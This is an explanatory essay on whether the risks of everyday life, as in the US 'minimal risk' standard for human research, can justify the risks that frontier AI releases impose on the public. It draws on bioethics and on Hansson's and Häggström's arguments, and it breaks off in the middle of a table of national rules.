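# Can the risks of everyday life set the limit for acceptable AI risk?

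## What acceptable risk and the risks of daily life mean

Acceptable risk is the amount of possible harm that a person, a company or a government will put up with for the sake of something else. Hardly any activity has zero risk, so whoever writes a safety rule has to choose a level above zero. One long-standing way to choose is to use a risk people already run in ordinary life as a yardstick. The level of that risk is called an everyday baseline.

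People now reason the same way about artificial intelligence. Suppose a woman drives to work five days a week, knowing that people die on the roads. In some sense, she accepts a yearly chance of death. May a company release a powerful AI system if it honestly estimates that the release will expose her to a yearly chance of death no greater than the one from her commute?

Even though the two numbers are equal, the answer is "yes" only if her driving shows which level of risk is acceptable, and if a company may impose on her (and on everybody else at the same time) a risk she may take for herself. Both premises are open to doubt. The comparison still deserves consideration, because US research ethics has relied on a very similar one for decades. Its "minimal risk" category covers studies no more dangerous than ordinary life or a routine check-up.

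### The vocabulary of risk

Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this definition from an international technical standard. Under it, a description of a risk must include both. For example, likelihood alone doesn't show whether a one-in-ten chance of a bruise is a greater risk than a one-in-a-million chance of death.

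Individual risk is the chance that one given person comes to harm in a stated period. Societal risk is the chance that a single event harms a given number of people or more. The two can come apart completely. Take a country of 50 million people in which everyone faces a yearly chance of death of 1 in 100,000 from some source (the figure is only for illustration). If the deaths come from scattered accidents, about 500 people die each year, and the chance that one accident kills a million is practically nil. Now let the source be a single catastrophe that would kill the whole population, with a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000. Each person's individual risk is exactly what it was. The expected number of deaths per year is also the same:

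50,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 500.

But in almost every year nobody dies, and in the remaining case everybody does. Road deaths follow the first pattern. Some of the harms that Koessler and colleagues list for AI, such as the loss of human control over AI systems, could follow the second. (They use "societal risk" more loosely, for any risk to people outside the company as opposed to risks to its business.)

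Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems at a given time. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 3 as examples, but much stronger systems exist now.

A risk threshold is a stated limit on the likelihood and severity of harm that someone will accept. For example, British nuclear regulation treats a yearly chance of death for a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. A capability threshold is a level of AI ability that triggers extra safeguards, and serves as a stand-in for a risk threshold. AI companies have mostly preferred capability thresholds because it is much easier to test whether a model can help with a cyberattack than to estimate how many people will suffer as a result.

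Koessler and colleagues propose using risk thresholds and capability thresholds together. A company first sets a risk threshold, for example that the likelihood of criminals using its AI system to cause a certain amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points. It then builds a risk model, which maps the steps by which the system could lead to that damage. The company uses the model to work out which capabilities would push the risk over the limit and which safeguards would bring it back under. Those capabilities become the capability thresholds, and the company relies mainly on them from day to day. The limit in the example applies to marginal risk, which is the risk that an AI system adds to a chosen baseline, such as the world without that system.

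This procedure starts from a number that the proposal doesn't supply. Whoever picks it has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. An everyday baseline is attractive because it seems to avoid those decisions. If the way people live has already settled how much risk is tolerable, a regulator could simply use that level.

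### The definition of minimal risk

The most developed rule of this form is in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), the US rules for research on human beings. A study counts as minimal risk when "the probability and magnitude of harm or discomfort anticipated" are no greater "in and of themselves" than those "ordinarily encountered in daily life" or in "routine physical or psychological examinations or tests". Probability and magnitude correspond to the likelihood and severity that define risk in the AI literature.

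The definition contains two yardsticks joined by "or", and routine examinations are much the better one because they form a short and fairly well-described list. The University of Nevada, Reno's *351. Research Risks*, a policy page for its own researchers, gives the stock example that taking a little blood from a healthy person is no riskier in a study than in a check-up. For children, the Institute of Medicine's *Ethical Conduct of Clinical Research Involving Children* (2004) suggests the well-child visit, which includes measuring and weighing, hearing and vision tests, and immunizations. Reviewers may disagree over details, but they know roughly what to look up.

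Daily life includes traffic, sport, housework and everything else people do, and the dangers vary widely even if skydivers are left out. The Institute of Medicine quotes the philosopher Kopelman's complaint that this half of the definition explains the obscure by the more obscure: a reviewer who is unsure whether a study is safe enough must now work out how dangerous normal life is. For most research, reviewers can rely largely on the examination half, because study procedures often resemble medical ones. AI has no obvious counterpart to the check-up, so anyone who applies the standard to AI must rely mainly on the daily-life half, which is vaguer.

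### Where the standard came from

The federal rules referred to daily life before they defined minimal risk. The National Academies' *Protecting Participants and Facilitating Social and Behavioral Sciences Research* compares the successive wordings, beginning with the regulations of May 1974. Under those regulations, a person was a "subject at risk" if, among other things, taking part in a study increased "the ordinary risks of daily life", including the known risks of a chosen occupation. Any increase over the risks of ordinary life therefore put the person at risk.

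Two months later Congress created the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects of Biomedical and Behavioral Research, whose tasks included determining when research on children is permissible. Children cannot give informed consent, which is a reason to leave them out of studies. But the Commission also saw a danger in leaving them out, because doctors would keep using accepted but untested treatments on children, some of them harmful. It needed a level of risk low enough for people who cannot consent but high enough to allow useful research, which a standard of no risk would have prevented.

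In *Research Involving Children* (1977), the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects defined minimal risk as the risk of physical or psychological harm normally met in the daily lives, or in the routine examinations, "of healthy children". Its examples include routine immunization, small changes in diet or schedule, blood and urine samples, and most questionnaires and puzzles. But the Commission said that questions on some topics can cause too much anxiety to qualify, and that a study that gathers damaging information about a child can qualify only if it adequately protects confidentiality.

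The 1974 test was whether a study adds to the risks of ordinary life, but under the new definition the study's risk is only compared in size with those risks. A study that is exactly as dangerous as a child's ordinary life therefore passes, although a child who takes part while ordinary life goes on faces about twice the danger. The same problem arises with AI. The woman who drives to work keeps driving after the company releases its system, so a risk "no greater than her commute" may be added to the risk of her commute and double it.

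The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare kept the word "healthy" in a 1979 proposal that covered research subjects in general, referring to "healthy individuals". The department, by then renamed Health and Human Services (HHS), dropped the phrase from its final rule in January 1981. HHS (1981) explained that it meant the risks in the daily lives of the research subjects themselves, a reading that later advisory bodies have disputed. As of June 2026, the special rules for research on prisoners still referred to the daily life of "healthy persons", according to *Definitions* in the eCFR, the government's continuously updated edition of the regulations.

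In 1991 a group of federal departments and agencies jointly adopted the general rules, now known as the Common Rule, in the FDA's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (1991). Its definition of minimal risk, which is still in force, added "discomfort" alongside harm and the phrase "in and of themselves".

### What the category does

Studies on adults may carry risks far above minimal. An institutional review board (IRB), the committee that must approve research on human beings at a US institution, can approve such a study if the risks are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge, and if the participants give informed consent. According to the Institute of Medicine, the underlying assumption is that adults can decide for themselves whether to accept such risks, even with no prospect of benefiting.

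Adult research that poses minimal risk can follow a simpler procedure. If a study is also on a published list of eligible types, the chair of the board or an experienced member can approve it without a full meeting, though only the full board can reject it. The board may also excuse the researcher from collecting signed consent forms if the study involves nothing that would normally need written consent outside research.

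In some cases the board can waive consent altogether. This is the closest the adult rules come to the AI question, because the researcher exposes people to a risk they have not agreed to. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, minimal risk is necessary but not sufficient for the general waiver. The board must also find that the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver, that any identifiable information in the study is needed in that form, and that the waiver will not harm the participants' rights and welfare. Where appropriate, the researcher must inform them afterwards. A developer therefore could not use this rule to justify imposing everyday-sized risks by meeting the minimal-risk condition alone.

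For children the category does work as a ceiling, with exceptions. Levine, Genel and colleagues (2011), in *Overcoming burdens in the regulation of clinical research in children*, set out the permitted routes:

| Risk to the child | What else the rules require |
|---|---|
| No more than minimal | Parental permission, and the child's assent where the child is capable of it |
| More than minimal, with a prospect of direct benefit | The benefit justifies the risk, and the balance is at least as good as that of the alternatives |
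| A minor increase over minimal, with no direct benefit | The study is likely to yield vital knowledge about a disorder or condition that the child has |
| Research that fits none of these routes | The federal health secretary consults experts, invites public comment and approves the study |

The permission and assent provisions apply to the later rows too. For a healthy child who stands to gain nothing, minimal risk is therefore the most that a local board can approve. A defender of everyday baselines for AI should want this version of the standard, since it limits what others may do to someone who has not consented and will not benefit, but even this version requires a parent's permission.

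### Three objections

Critics of minimal risk have raised three objections that also bear on AI. The relativity objection is that an everyday baseline depends on whose daily life one chooses, so a standard taken from a dangerous neighbourhood permits more risk than one taken from a safe one. The aggregation objection is that a risk that is small for each person can be very large when summed over, or shared by, many people. The inconsistency objection is that reviewers who apply the same standard to the same risk reach different verdicts.

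People worried about inconsistency before the rule was final. The Department of Health, Education, and Welfare's *Proposed Regulations on Research Involving Children* (1978) records the comment that the definition was too vague because each board would set its own standard. The department answered that a more rigid definition would fail given the many kinds of risk that children face in medical, psychological and social research. That is a fair point, but in making it the department conceded most of the objection. According to Levine and colleagues, the rules deliberately left the decision to each board because the Commission was committed to local control.

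### From research participants to the public

The aggregation objection has had less force in research ethics because of the setting for which the Commission and the department wrote the standard. A study usually has a limited number of participants. An investigator deals with them, or with information about them, and a board of at least five people, one of them from outside the institution, has reviewed the plan. Participants have normally agreed to take part, or a parent has agreed for them, and those who have agreed can leave at any time without penalty. If something goes wrong, the board can suspend the study. With these protections in place, leaving the number of people exposed out of the definition of minimal risk does little harm.

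The rules take some account of accumulated risk. The Institute of Medicine points out that several procedures, each of minimal risk, can together exceed it. For example, a series of blood draws in a short time may pose more than minimal risk even if a single draw does not. But this concerns risks that accumulate within one participant, and the regulations offer much less for people outside the study. Volunteers in a smallpox vaccine trial, for instance, could infect those around them. The Institute of Medicine argues that reviewers should normally consider such dangers as part of their wider moral responsibility, but acknowledges that the regulations emphasize the participants.

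One provision fits AI especially poorly. Under it, a board weighing risks and benefits should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge a study produces, such as effects on public policy. It is sensible to leave those effects to others when the study involves a survey or a blood test. But with frontier AI, people are worried about the effects of using the finished product, and a reviewer who followed this provision would have to set most of them aside.

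The Common Rule also does not govern the release of an AI model to the public. It covers research that federal departments conduct, support or regulate, and its human subjects are living individuals about whom an investigator obtains information. A federally funded study of how patients use a chatbot could well fall under it. The woman on her way to work, who may never have used the company's system, is not a research subject, and no board has to ask whether her share of the risk is minimal. Anyone who applies the standard to her is arguing by analogy, and has to show that an everyday baseline still makes sense without the consent, small number of participants and outside review that came with it in research.

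## Moral arguments for and against using everyday risk as a limit

A risk can be common and still be wrong to impose. Every large city has a fairly steady burglary rate, but nobody thinks a newcomer may commit burglaries as long as they stay within that rate. Anyone who wants to use everyday risk as a limit has to explain why other everyday risks are acceptable to impose when burglary is not.

Research ethicists have worked hardest on this problem in the case of children, who cannot give the consent that helps to justify research on adults. In *A Defense of The-Risks-of-Daily-Life*, Binik (2017) reviews the main answers and adds her own. She considers procedures that carry some risk and offer the child no medical benefit, such as an extra blood draw done only for the research. She thinks a good limit on such risks must apply to children of every age, fit common beliefs about how to treat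 them, and come with a reason for drawing the line at that level.

### Risk replacement

Freedman, Fuks and Weijer (1993), in *In Loco Parentis*, described review boards as stand-ins for parents that can filter out studies whose risk is too high. One of their arguments for drawing the line at the risks of daily life, as Binik reports it, goes roughly like this:

1. While a child takes part in a study, she is not doing what she would otherwise have done.
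2. What she would otherwise have done carries the ordinary risks of daily life.
3. The study is no riskier than that.
4. Therefore the study does not increase the total risk she runs.

The daily-life limit follows if we add the moral premise that researchers may involve a child for the good of others as long as she ends up no worse off. An hour at the clinic replaces an hour on the climbing frame, so if the two are equally risky, her total risk stays the same. This argument doesn't depend on whether anyone ever approved of the risks of playgrounds. It would also answer the complaint that a study as dangerous as ordinary life doubles a child's danger.

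Binik objects that a child can face the risks of research and of everyday life at the same time. For example, if she takes an experimental drug at a clinic and goes cycling while it is still acting on her body, she faces the risks of both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Clinical Research* notes that someone who drives to a clinic for a study may only postpone a trip to the mall, in which case the study doubles their risk of a car accident. The same entry adds that, on a strict reading, investigators would have to find out what risks each volunteer would otherwise face and enroll only those whose plans were at least as risky as the study. They could enroll a child who had a motocross lesson that afternoon, but would have to turn away one who planned to stay home and read.

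Freedman and colleagues wrote only that research risks are "to a degree substitutive, rather than additive", so they would probably accept Binik's point. Their argument works for procedures whose dangers end with the visit, and Binik still accepts it for those.

### Social acceptance

Freedman and colleagues also argued that people endorse the risks of daily life. The level of risk in question, they wrote, is "not simply accepted but is deemed socially acceptable". Spelled out, the argument is:

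1. Society approves of the risks of an ordinary childhood, and does not merely put up with them.
2. If society approves of a level of risk for children in one activity, a similar level is acceptable in another.
3. Therefore researchers may expose children to the ordinary level of risk.

Society doesn't approve of some everyday risks, such as the bullying or abuse that many children face. Binik excludes these risks by counting only the daily lives of children who are "not unduly burdened", roughly those who are faring well.

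A more damaging objection, from the bioethicist David Wendler, is that people mostly ignore daily risks and so never approve of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy develops this objection. Crossing a street involves more hazards than anyone could list, and a person who attended to all of them would never get across. So psychologically healthy people treat very unlikely harms as if they could not happen. Which risks they ignore depends partly on how familiar an activity is and how much in control they feel, and neither is a good guide to the actual danger. Sometimes ignoring a risk is rational, because worrying about it would do the person more harm than good. But that is only a reason for her not to worry, and it doesn't justify someone else exposing her to the same risk for the benefit of third parties.

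The people who wrote the standard seem to have shared the confusion. According to the encyclopedia entry, Paul Ramsey reported that members of the National Commission often used "minimal" and "negligible" interchangeably, which suggests that they saw no chance of serious harm in minimal-risk research. But they then asked for guaranteed compensation for serious injuries. Writers who apply the standard also concede part of Wendler's point. *When is informed consent required in cluster randomized trials in health research?*, a paper on trials that assign whole groups of people to one treatment or another, describes daily risks as ones most people assume "often unthinkingly".

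### A trade between safety and a meaningful life

Binik thinks the appeal to social acceptance is on the right track but doesn't explain why daily risks deserve approval. Her own argument tries to supply the explanation:

1. People accept the risks of ordinary activities, and would mostly go on accepting them if they knew the figures.
2. They do so because these activities belong to ways of life that their community values.
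3. Giving up some safety for such a way of life is reasonable, at least in a society where children flourish.
4. Clinical research is also a socially valuable activity in which people run risks without a matching benefit to themselves.
5. Therefore researchers may expose children to risks like those of daily life.

This is also her answer to Wendler. She agrees that people judge risk badly. They overestimate rare causes of death, underestimate common ones, and expect bad things to happen to somebody else. But she denies that these mistakes explain why people go on with their everyday activities. Parents deciding whether to take a child to the grocery store consider whether they need groceries and whether the trip is a good use of time. Binik thinks most would still go if they learned that they had badly underestimated the danger of car travel. In her view, their lack of interest in the statistics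 reflects what they value, and she sees nothing irrational in it.

Wendler could reply that families travel by car because they benefit from it. Similarly, a child who risks bruises at a playground gets fun and exercise in return, whereas the minimal-risk limit applies to procedures that don't benefit the child. Binik answers that many everyday risks don't benefit the child either, such as a car ride on a parent's work errand. She adds that communities ask their members to do things for everyone's benefit. Few people object to children sorting the recycling, even though the children may cut themselves and the benefit goes mainly to people not yet born.

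Binik's defence depends heavily on the claim that informed people would go on accepting daily risks, which she supports with plausible illustrations rather than data. She allows that strong evidence could persuade people that an activity isn't worth the danger, in which case it would no longer count as a proper comparison. She also notes that people work to reduce some daily risks, for instance by putting children in car seats, and suggests that the right comparison is with car travel as responsible people do it. These concessions make her view more believable but much less useful to a regulator who needs a numerical limit. If someone learns that recycling carries a 1 in 1,000 risk of a cut, she says, that alone doesn't settle whether children should recycle. Her defence justifies certain activities together with their risks, and it is hard to see how anyone could apply the same level of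 risk to a new activity without asking what that activity is worth.

### Other activities to compare with

Several ethicists prefer to compare research with a narrower activity than daily life as a whole. David Resnik argued in 2005 for keeping only the routine medical examination, the clearer half of the US definition. Binik argues that check-ups are a poor guide to risks that don't benefit the child, because doctors examine children for the children's own good. The limit would also rule out nearly all research that carries any net risk, meaning risk that the chance of medical benefit doesn't make up for. Wendler (2006), in *Three Steps to Protecting Pediatric Research Participants from Excessive Risks*, points out that the guidelines endorsed by the American Academy of Pediatrics recommend only one invasive examination for healthy children, a heel stick at birth. And the limit would tighten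 whenever medicine became safer. The ethics of a research blood draw would then depend on whether doctors still happen to draw blood at check-ups, an objection raised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. An AI limit tied to road deaths would likewise tighten if cars got safer.

Wendler proposed comparing research with charitable activities that society considers acceptable for children. On Global Youth Service Day, children plant crops, dig wells and visit the sick. Like research participants, they take small risks to help strangers, without being certain that their help will make a difference. Binik thinks this comparison is close but too narrow, because it leaves out other valuable causes such as promoting religious harmony. It also doesn't cover babies, although medicine needs research on them. Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, keeps children under 16 off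 its construction sites and doesn't take children under five at all.

In 1980, Terrence Ackerman set the limit at the risk to which it is appropriate to expose a child on purpose, in the family, for educational reasons. Parents make children wash dishes, at some risk of cuts, and may make them sit for hours in an emergency room while a doctor treats a sibling's broken arm. But good parents disagree about what is appropriate. Binik gives the example of James Mill, who had his son John Stuart learning Greek at three. The son became one of the most influential philosophers of his century, but he blamed his father's methods for a severe depression at twenty. It is unclear whether a review board should count that upbringing as within Ackerman's limit.

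The philosopher Alex John London compares research with socially valuable service, such as volunteer firefighting, in which people accept danger on behalf of their community. The comparison suits adults better than children, and it can justify a limit well above everyday risk. However, volunteer firefighters choose the work, train for it and can resign, unlike many of the people AI could harm.

Wendler, Ackerman and London disagree about the right comparison, but each looks for an activity where some people properly take risks for the sake of others. None of them thinks a risk is acceptable just because it is the same size as one people already accept.

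### Why a smaller risk need not be acceptable

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has made the same point about risk in general. Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*, lists ten errors common in public debate. The one that matters most here is the "sheer size fallacy", which Curry (2013) reprints in a post of the same title:

> X is accepted.
> Y is a smaller risk than X.
> Y should be accepted.

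A comparison of risks can guide a decision directly only if it is between options in that decision. A pesticide, for example, should be compared with other pesticides or with ways of farming without it. One of Hansson's examples of a comparison that fails this test is the claim that people must put up with a chemical because it is less likely to harm them than lightning. Nobody is offering them a choice between the two. Hansson adds that people hardly ever accept a risk by itself, but rather a package that includes it. The woman who drives to work has accepted a job, a house she can afford and a car journey between them. If someone offered her the same package with half the chance of a fatal crash, she would take it. Her commute therefore doesn't show that she accepts a set amount of risk each year, which others may impose on her.

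By the same reasoning, a company deciding whether to release an AI system should compare releasing it with waiting, adding safeguards, restricting access, or not releasing it at all. If a month's delay would remove most of the danger with few drawbacks, it doesn't matter that releasing the system now would be less dangerous than driving.

Comparing AI risk with everyday risk can still be useful, because someone who accepts a large risk and rejects a smaller one owes an explanation, and sometimes there isn't one. For AI, there are several obvious possible explanations, including who benefits, who chose the risk and what else could have been done. The arguments from replacement, acceptance and a meaningful life are best read as attempts to supply the premise that the sheer size fallacy leaves out.

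Two more of Hansson's fallacies bear on AI. The "technocratic fallacy" is to conclude that scientists should decide whether a risk is acceptable because the size of the risk is a scientific question. The "proof-seeking fallacy" is to conclude that nobody should act because there is no scientific proof of danger. An everyday baseline can encourage both, because it makes a moral decision look like a measurement and may lead people to treat a danger that nobody can measure as if it were below the limit.

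### Choosing a risk and having it imposed

Hansson (2004) writes in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* that risks do not just exist but are "taken, run, or imposed". It makes a moral difference whether a man who hopes to make a fortune gambles with his own life or with someone else's, even if the odds are the same. Wolff, another philosopher of risk, similarly argues that the cause of a hazard is a separate variable that risk assessments have neglected.

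Standard risk analysis compares a project's total benefits with its total risks. In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) imagines a polluting factory in Sweden. The country as a whole may gain more from the factory than it loses in health, but the neighbours bear all of the health risk and get only a small share of the money. He also finds it odd that in mainstream economics, benefits to the poor don't justify taking goods from the rich against their will, while in risk analysis the rich may endanger the poor whenever the total benefits outweigh the total risks.

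Hansson proposes that everyone has a moral right not to be exposed to risk by other people's actions. The right can be overridden, but anyone who does so must justify exposing the particular person, whom he calls Ms Smith, and not just show that the risk is acceptable in the abstract. An everyday baseline is better in this respect than comparing total risks and benefits, because it limits the chance that Ms Smith herself will be harmed. But it still uses risks she chose to justify imposing one she didn't choose.

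### Does AI risk replace anything?

Many of the harms that people fear from frontier AI would add to the risks of everyday life. An hour with a chatbot may well replace an hour on a bicycle, and with it the risk of cycling. But a cyberattack on the power grid, or an AI system that escaped human control, would affect people whether they were using a chatbot, driving or asleep. Releasing an AI model is therefore much more like giving someone Binik's experimental drug, whose effects last after the clinic visit, except that the release also exposes people who never volunteered for the risk.

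One version of the replacement argument does better. In 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed that each person has a "Faust parameter", the highest probability of human extinction they would accept in exchange for continued AI development. He put his own at 2%. According to *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025), his reason was that many other things threaten to wipe out humanity, and AI might save us from them. If AI removed more danger than it created, the total risk would fall. This argument avoids the sheer size fallacy because it compares a world with advanced AI to a world without it. But it no longer depends on the risk of commuting. Testing it requires knowing how likely humanity is to perish without advanced AI, and how much AI would change that likelihood.

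Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity's chance of surviving 35 releases would be 0.98 to the power 35, or about 49%. A limit based on everyday risk has the same problem unless it covers all releases together. Ten models, each as dangerous to the commuter as a year of driving, would expose her to roughly ten times that risk.

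The two arguments from acceptance don't carry over easily to AI either. People may use AI every day without having approved of its worst possible effects, just as they cross streets without having approved of being run over. Binik's argument is easier to extend, because a developer could say that AI, like medical research, is a valuable cause that may produce cures and other benefits. But she appeals to activities that a community already values, knows well and has learned to make safer. A newly released AI model has no such history, and it may change the community's way of life instead of supporting it. People might accept AI's risks for the sake of its benefits if asked, but a developer cannot infer this from the fact that they drive.

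### The taxi and the bridge

Häggström's paper opens with a thought experiment. You are in the back of a taxi with your two closest family members when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed by the delay, suggests jumping the gap. This would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. You would say no. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who was then deciding whether to release the model GPT-5. In both cases, someone hopes for a good result and risks a far worse one.

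Häggström then lists three differences, all of which he thinks call for more restraint from Altman than from the driver. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability that an AI release will end in disaster, whereas the passenger knows that his own risk is 1%. The stakes of an AI release are also much larger on both sides, since the product could be very useful and eight billion lives could be lost instead of four. Finally, the driver, unlike Altman, asked the people he was putting at risk.

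The point about consent is convincing, but the one about stakes is less so. The bridge example is easy to judge partly because five minutes is worth almost nothing. If a passenger were dying and the hospital lay across the canal, a 1% risk might be worth taking. So the example shows that a small benefit cannot justify a 1% chance of killing everyone, but not how large the benefit would have to be, which Häggström says he cannot quantify.

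Häggström also makes some use of everyday risk. If the driver proposed a manoeuvre with a fatal-crash probability of 10⁻³⁰, he would not object, because he runs far greater risks whenever he crosses a street. He even suspects that his crossing a street is more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, since small accidents sometimes have enormous consequences. A wrong turn and a chance meeting in Sarajevo in 1914, for example, helped to start the First World War. Using everyday risk to identify a risk too small to be worth discussing is more modest than using it to set the highest risk a company may impose.

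Nearly all the disagreement is about risks between 10⁻³⁰ and one in a hundred. Häggström puts the present risk from AI in the double-digit percentages, though he admits that this is his own judgement and that others may contest it. He thinks developers should have to show that the risk is small before they deploy a system. That seems right whatever one thinks of his estimate, because a developer who cannot estimate the risk cannot honestly claim that it is smaller than the risk of driving.

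### Release as an experiment on the public

If releasing a powerful AI system is in effect an experiment on everybody, the public might deserve some of the protections that research participants have. Linnet Taylor makes this case in *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. After the medical crimes of the Nazis and the Tuskegee syphilis study, bioethicists drew up codes to protect human subjects. Software companies have no equivalent, and they are used to releasing unfinished products and watching what people do with them. Taylor calls generative AI an extreme example. Students have used it to cheat, and lawyers have filed briefs citing nonexistent cases it generated. It is hard to opt out because companies are building the technology into the basic layers of software that everyone uses.

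Releasing an AI model is partly like running an experiment, because developers learn things from the release that they could not learn beforehand. Häggström notes that people kept finding new capabilities in GPT-4 for months after its release in 2023. OpenAI had concluded in its technical report that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that fully understanding these risks would take further research. But companies release products mainly to sell them, and they learn something from every new product, even a new kind of ladder, so learning from a release is not enough to make it an experiment. The comparison is strongest where the possible harm is serious, poorly understood and likely to fall on people who never bought the product.

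In US research, a waiver of consent depends not only on a risk limit but also on other conditions and a review board's approval. It would be odd for a company that accepts the comparison with research to claim the same permission to proceed without consent but not seek a board's approval.

Everyday risks are also used to argue for looser limits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a group of writers who think that society regulates research too heavily. They argue that ambulances endanger pedestrians to help patients, and factories endanger workers to supply customers, yet nobody demands an ethics review for each journey or shift. These writers would require only that participants consent and receive a fair wage. Even this lighter standard is hard to apply to AI, because a commuter exposed to AI risk has neither consented to it nor been paid.

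Häggström concludes that informed consent, as doctors understand it, won't work for projects that affect whole societies, such as AI development. Giving each person a veto would let one refusal among eight billion stop the project, but without vetoes some people would bear the risk without having agreed to it. He would instead accept the collective consent of a democracy if AI risk were a central issue in its elections and voters knew what was at stake. Writing in August 2025, he thought neither condition held.

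### The reply from traffic and industry

The best reply to these objections about consent is that they would also rule out driving. Other people's cars endanger the commuter every day, though she never agreed to the risk and many of those drivers do nothing for her. Hansson writes that if everyone could veto every risk, you could stop him from driving in your town, he could stop you from heating your house with coal, and society would come to a standstill. He therefore looks for a rule that allows traffic without letting people use others as they please.

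One argument begins with the rule that a risk is permissible if the benefit outweighs it. This rule lets one person endanger another for profit. Requiring the benefit to go to the person at risk would stop all traffic, because most individual drivers do nothing for most pedestrians. Judging the practice of driving as a whole avoids both problems. You may drive near me because I may drive near you, and both of us are better off in a town with cars.

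Not everyone runs the same kind of risk, so Hansson widens the rule. One factory may pollute your air to make something only other people use, while a distant factory pollutes their air to make something you use. People exchange risks and benefits through long chains of this kind. These exchanges may be good for everyone involved, but they might also greatly benefit a protected upper class while leaving the workers who face the danger only slightly better off. Hansson therefore adds a fairness condition. Under his final proposal, people may expose someone to a risk only within an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that benefits that person.

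Hansson calls this proposal preliminary, and "equitable" needs more explanation. But it explains why traffic is permissible without everyone's consent, so it gives AI developers a fair test. They could argue that the commuter already benefits from AI, or soon will, through better medicine and cheaper services, even if she never uses a chatbot. The benefit need not come from the same company or be of the same kind as the risk. If the chance of catastrophe were small enough, the arrangement might benefit her overall.

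Justifying AI risk as part of a fair exchange raises two difficulties. First, drivers endanger each other more or less mutually, whereas a handful of companies can impose the risks of frontier AI on everyone else, who can do nothing comparable in return. The benefits may also be uneven, since Häggström expects AI to disrupt the labour market severely even without a catastrophe. Second, people get their share of the benefits only if the system of exchange lasts. After a fatal road accident, the roads still carry food and ambulances to everyone else, including the victim's family. An AI catastrophe that killed everyone would destroy the system that was supposed to benefit them in return for the risk.

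Neither difficulty proves that releasing frontier AI is wrong. Under Hansson's rule, a small enough risk in a fair enough system could be permissible without each person's agreement. But the developer would have to show that people like the commuter gain from the system and get a fair share of what it produces, and the danger of her drive to work is not evidence of either.

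## Rules and court cases on whose daily life counts

A commuter's risk depends on where she lives. Her yearly chance of dying in a crash may be very small on the quiet roads of a rich country and more than ten times larger on crowded, badly lit roads in a poorer one. A company that promises to put people at no more risk than their commute therefore offers much less protection to those on the dangerous roads. This is the relativity objection, which research ethicists have argued about for decades because the US definition of minimal risk mentions "daily life" without specifying whose.

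### The absolute and relative readings

Kopelman, who complained that the daily-life half of the definition was obscure, also distinguished two ways of reading it. *How best to interpret the minimal risk threshold in the EU Regulation* (Różyńska, 2025) explains that daily life means the lives of the people in the study on the relative reading, and the life of a normal, average, healthy person on the absolute reading, whoever is in the study.

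In an invented example, a research procedure carries a 10 in 100,000 chance of serious injury. In an ordinary month, children in a safe suburb face a 2 in 100,000 chance of such an injury, and children in a dangerous district face a 20 in 100,000 chance. On the relative reading, a review board must reject the study in the suburb but may approve it in the district, which gives an investigator with a risky study a reason to recruit the children who are already worst off. Kopelman rejected the relative reading because it allows this kind of exploitation. On the absolute reading, with the suburb as the standard, the board rejects the study in both places.

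The study adds the same 1 in 10,000 chance of injury for a child in the district as for a suburban child, and the injury is just as bad. This is true even though a defender of the relative reading could argue that the study makes less difference in the district, because it raises a child's risk there by half but makes a suburban child's risk six times as large. Sometimes the child who is already in danger is also easier to harm. Wendler's example is sick children who have many blood draws as part of their treatment. The draws they have already had may make anemia more likely, yet a board might be tempted to call a few more draws minimal risk for them.

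A board using the absolute reading can still consider who the participants are. On Wendler's account, the board estimates the study's risks for the children who would take part, then compares those risks with the ones average children face in daily life. If some participants have panic disorder, for instance, a brain scan is riskier for them, and the board should count that added risk.

HHS took the relative view in 1981, but most American advisory bodies have since taken the absolute one. According to Różyńska, these include two federal advisory committees and the Institute of Medicine, and the FDA agrees with them. They compare research risks with those in the daily life of "normal, average, healthy children living in safe environments" who are the same age as the participants. In 2005, the pediatricians and ethicists Robert Nelson and Lainie Friedman Ross also defended a single standard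 of research risk for all children.

Health alone would not be enough to define the reference group, since a healthy child may live in a war zone. In *On the Minimal Risk Threshold in Research With Children*, Binik uses "not unduly burdened" children as the reference group, rejecting both healthy children and the actual subjects. Her later defence of the daily-life standard lists what "not unduly burdened" children have: health, the satisfaction of biological needs, interesting things to do, good relationships, time to play, bodily integrity and happiness.

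This description of a good childhood doesn't settle how much risk such a childhood contains. A child in a city flat and a child on a farm with horses and tractors might both have everything on the list, yet face different risks. It is also hard to decide whether a child is unduly burdened, or what counts as "safe environments", without already having a view about how much danger is too much. Someone therefore has to make part of the judgement about acceptable risk before the comparison can start.

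Resnik, in *Making Sense of the Undue Burden Interpretation of Minimal Risk*, a comment on Binik's proposal, notes that the US rules also allow some studies with a minor increase over minimal risk. The choice of reference group therefore affects both limits, because the higher one is measured from the lower. *Why the Debate over Minimal Risk Needs to be Reconsidered* argues that framing the dispute as absolute versus relative hinders progress. That seems right, since people who agree on a fixed reference group can still disagree widely about which group to use.

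### What national rules specify

In 2006, Wendler compared the rules of several countries and international bodies. The table gives their limits on research risks to children that come without a compensating medical benefit. Some of the rules have changed since.

| Rule, as of 2006 | Limit on risk | Whose life sets the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Kenya, India | The risk must be low | Nobody's; the committee decides |
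| Council of Europe, UK Medical Research Council | At most a "very slight and temporary" effect on health | Nobody's; the committee decides what is slight |
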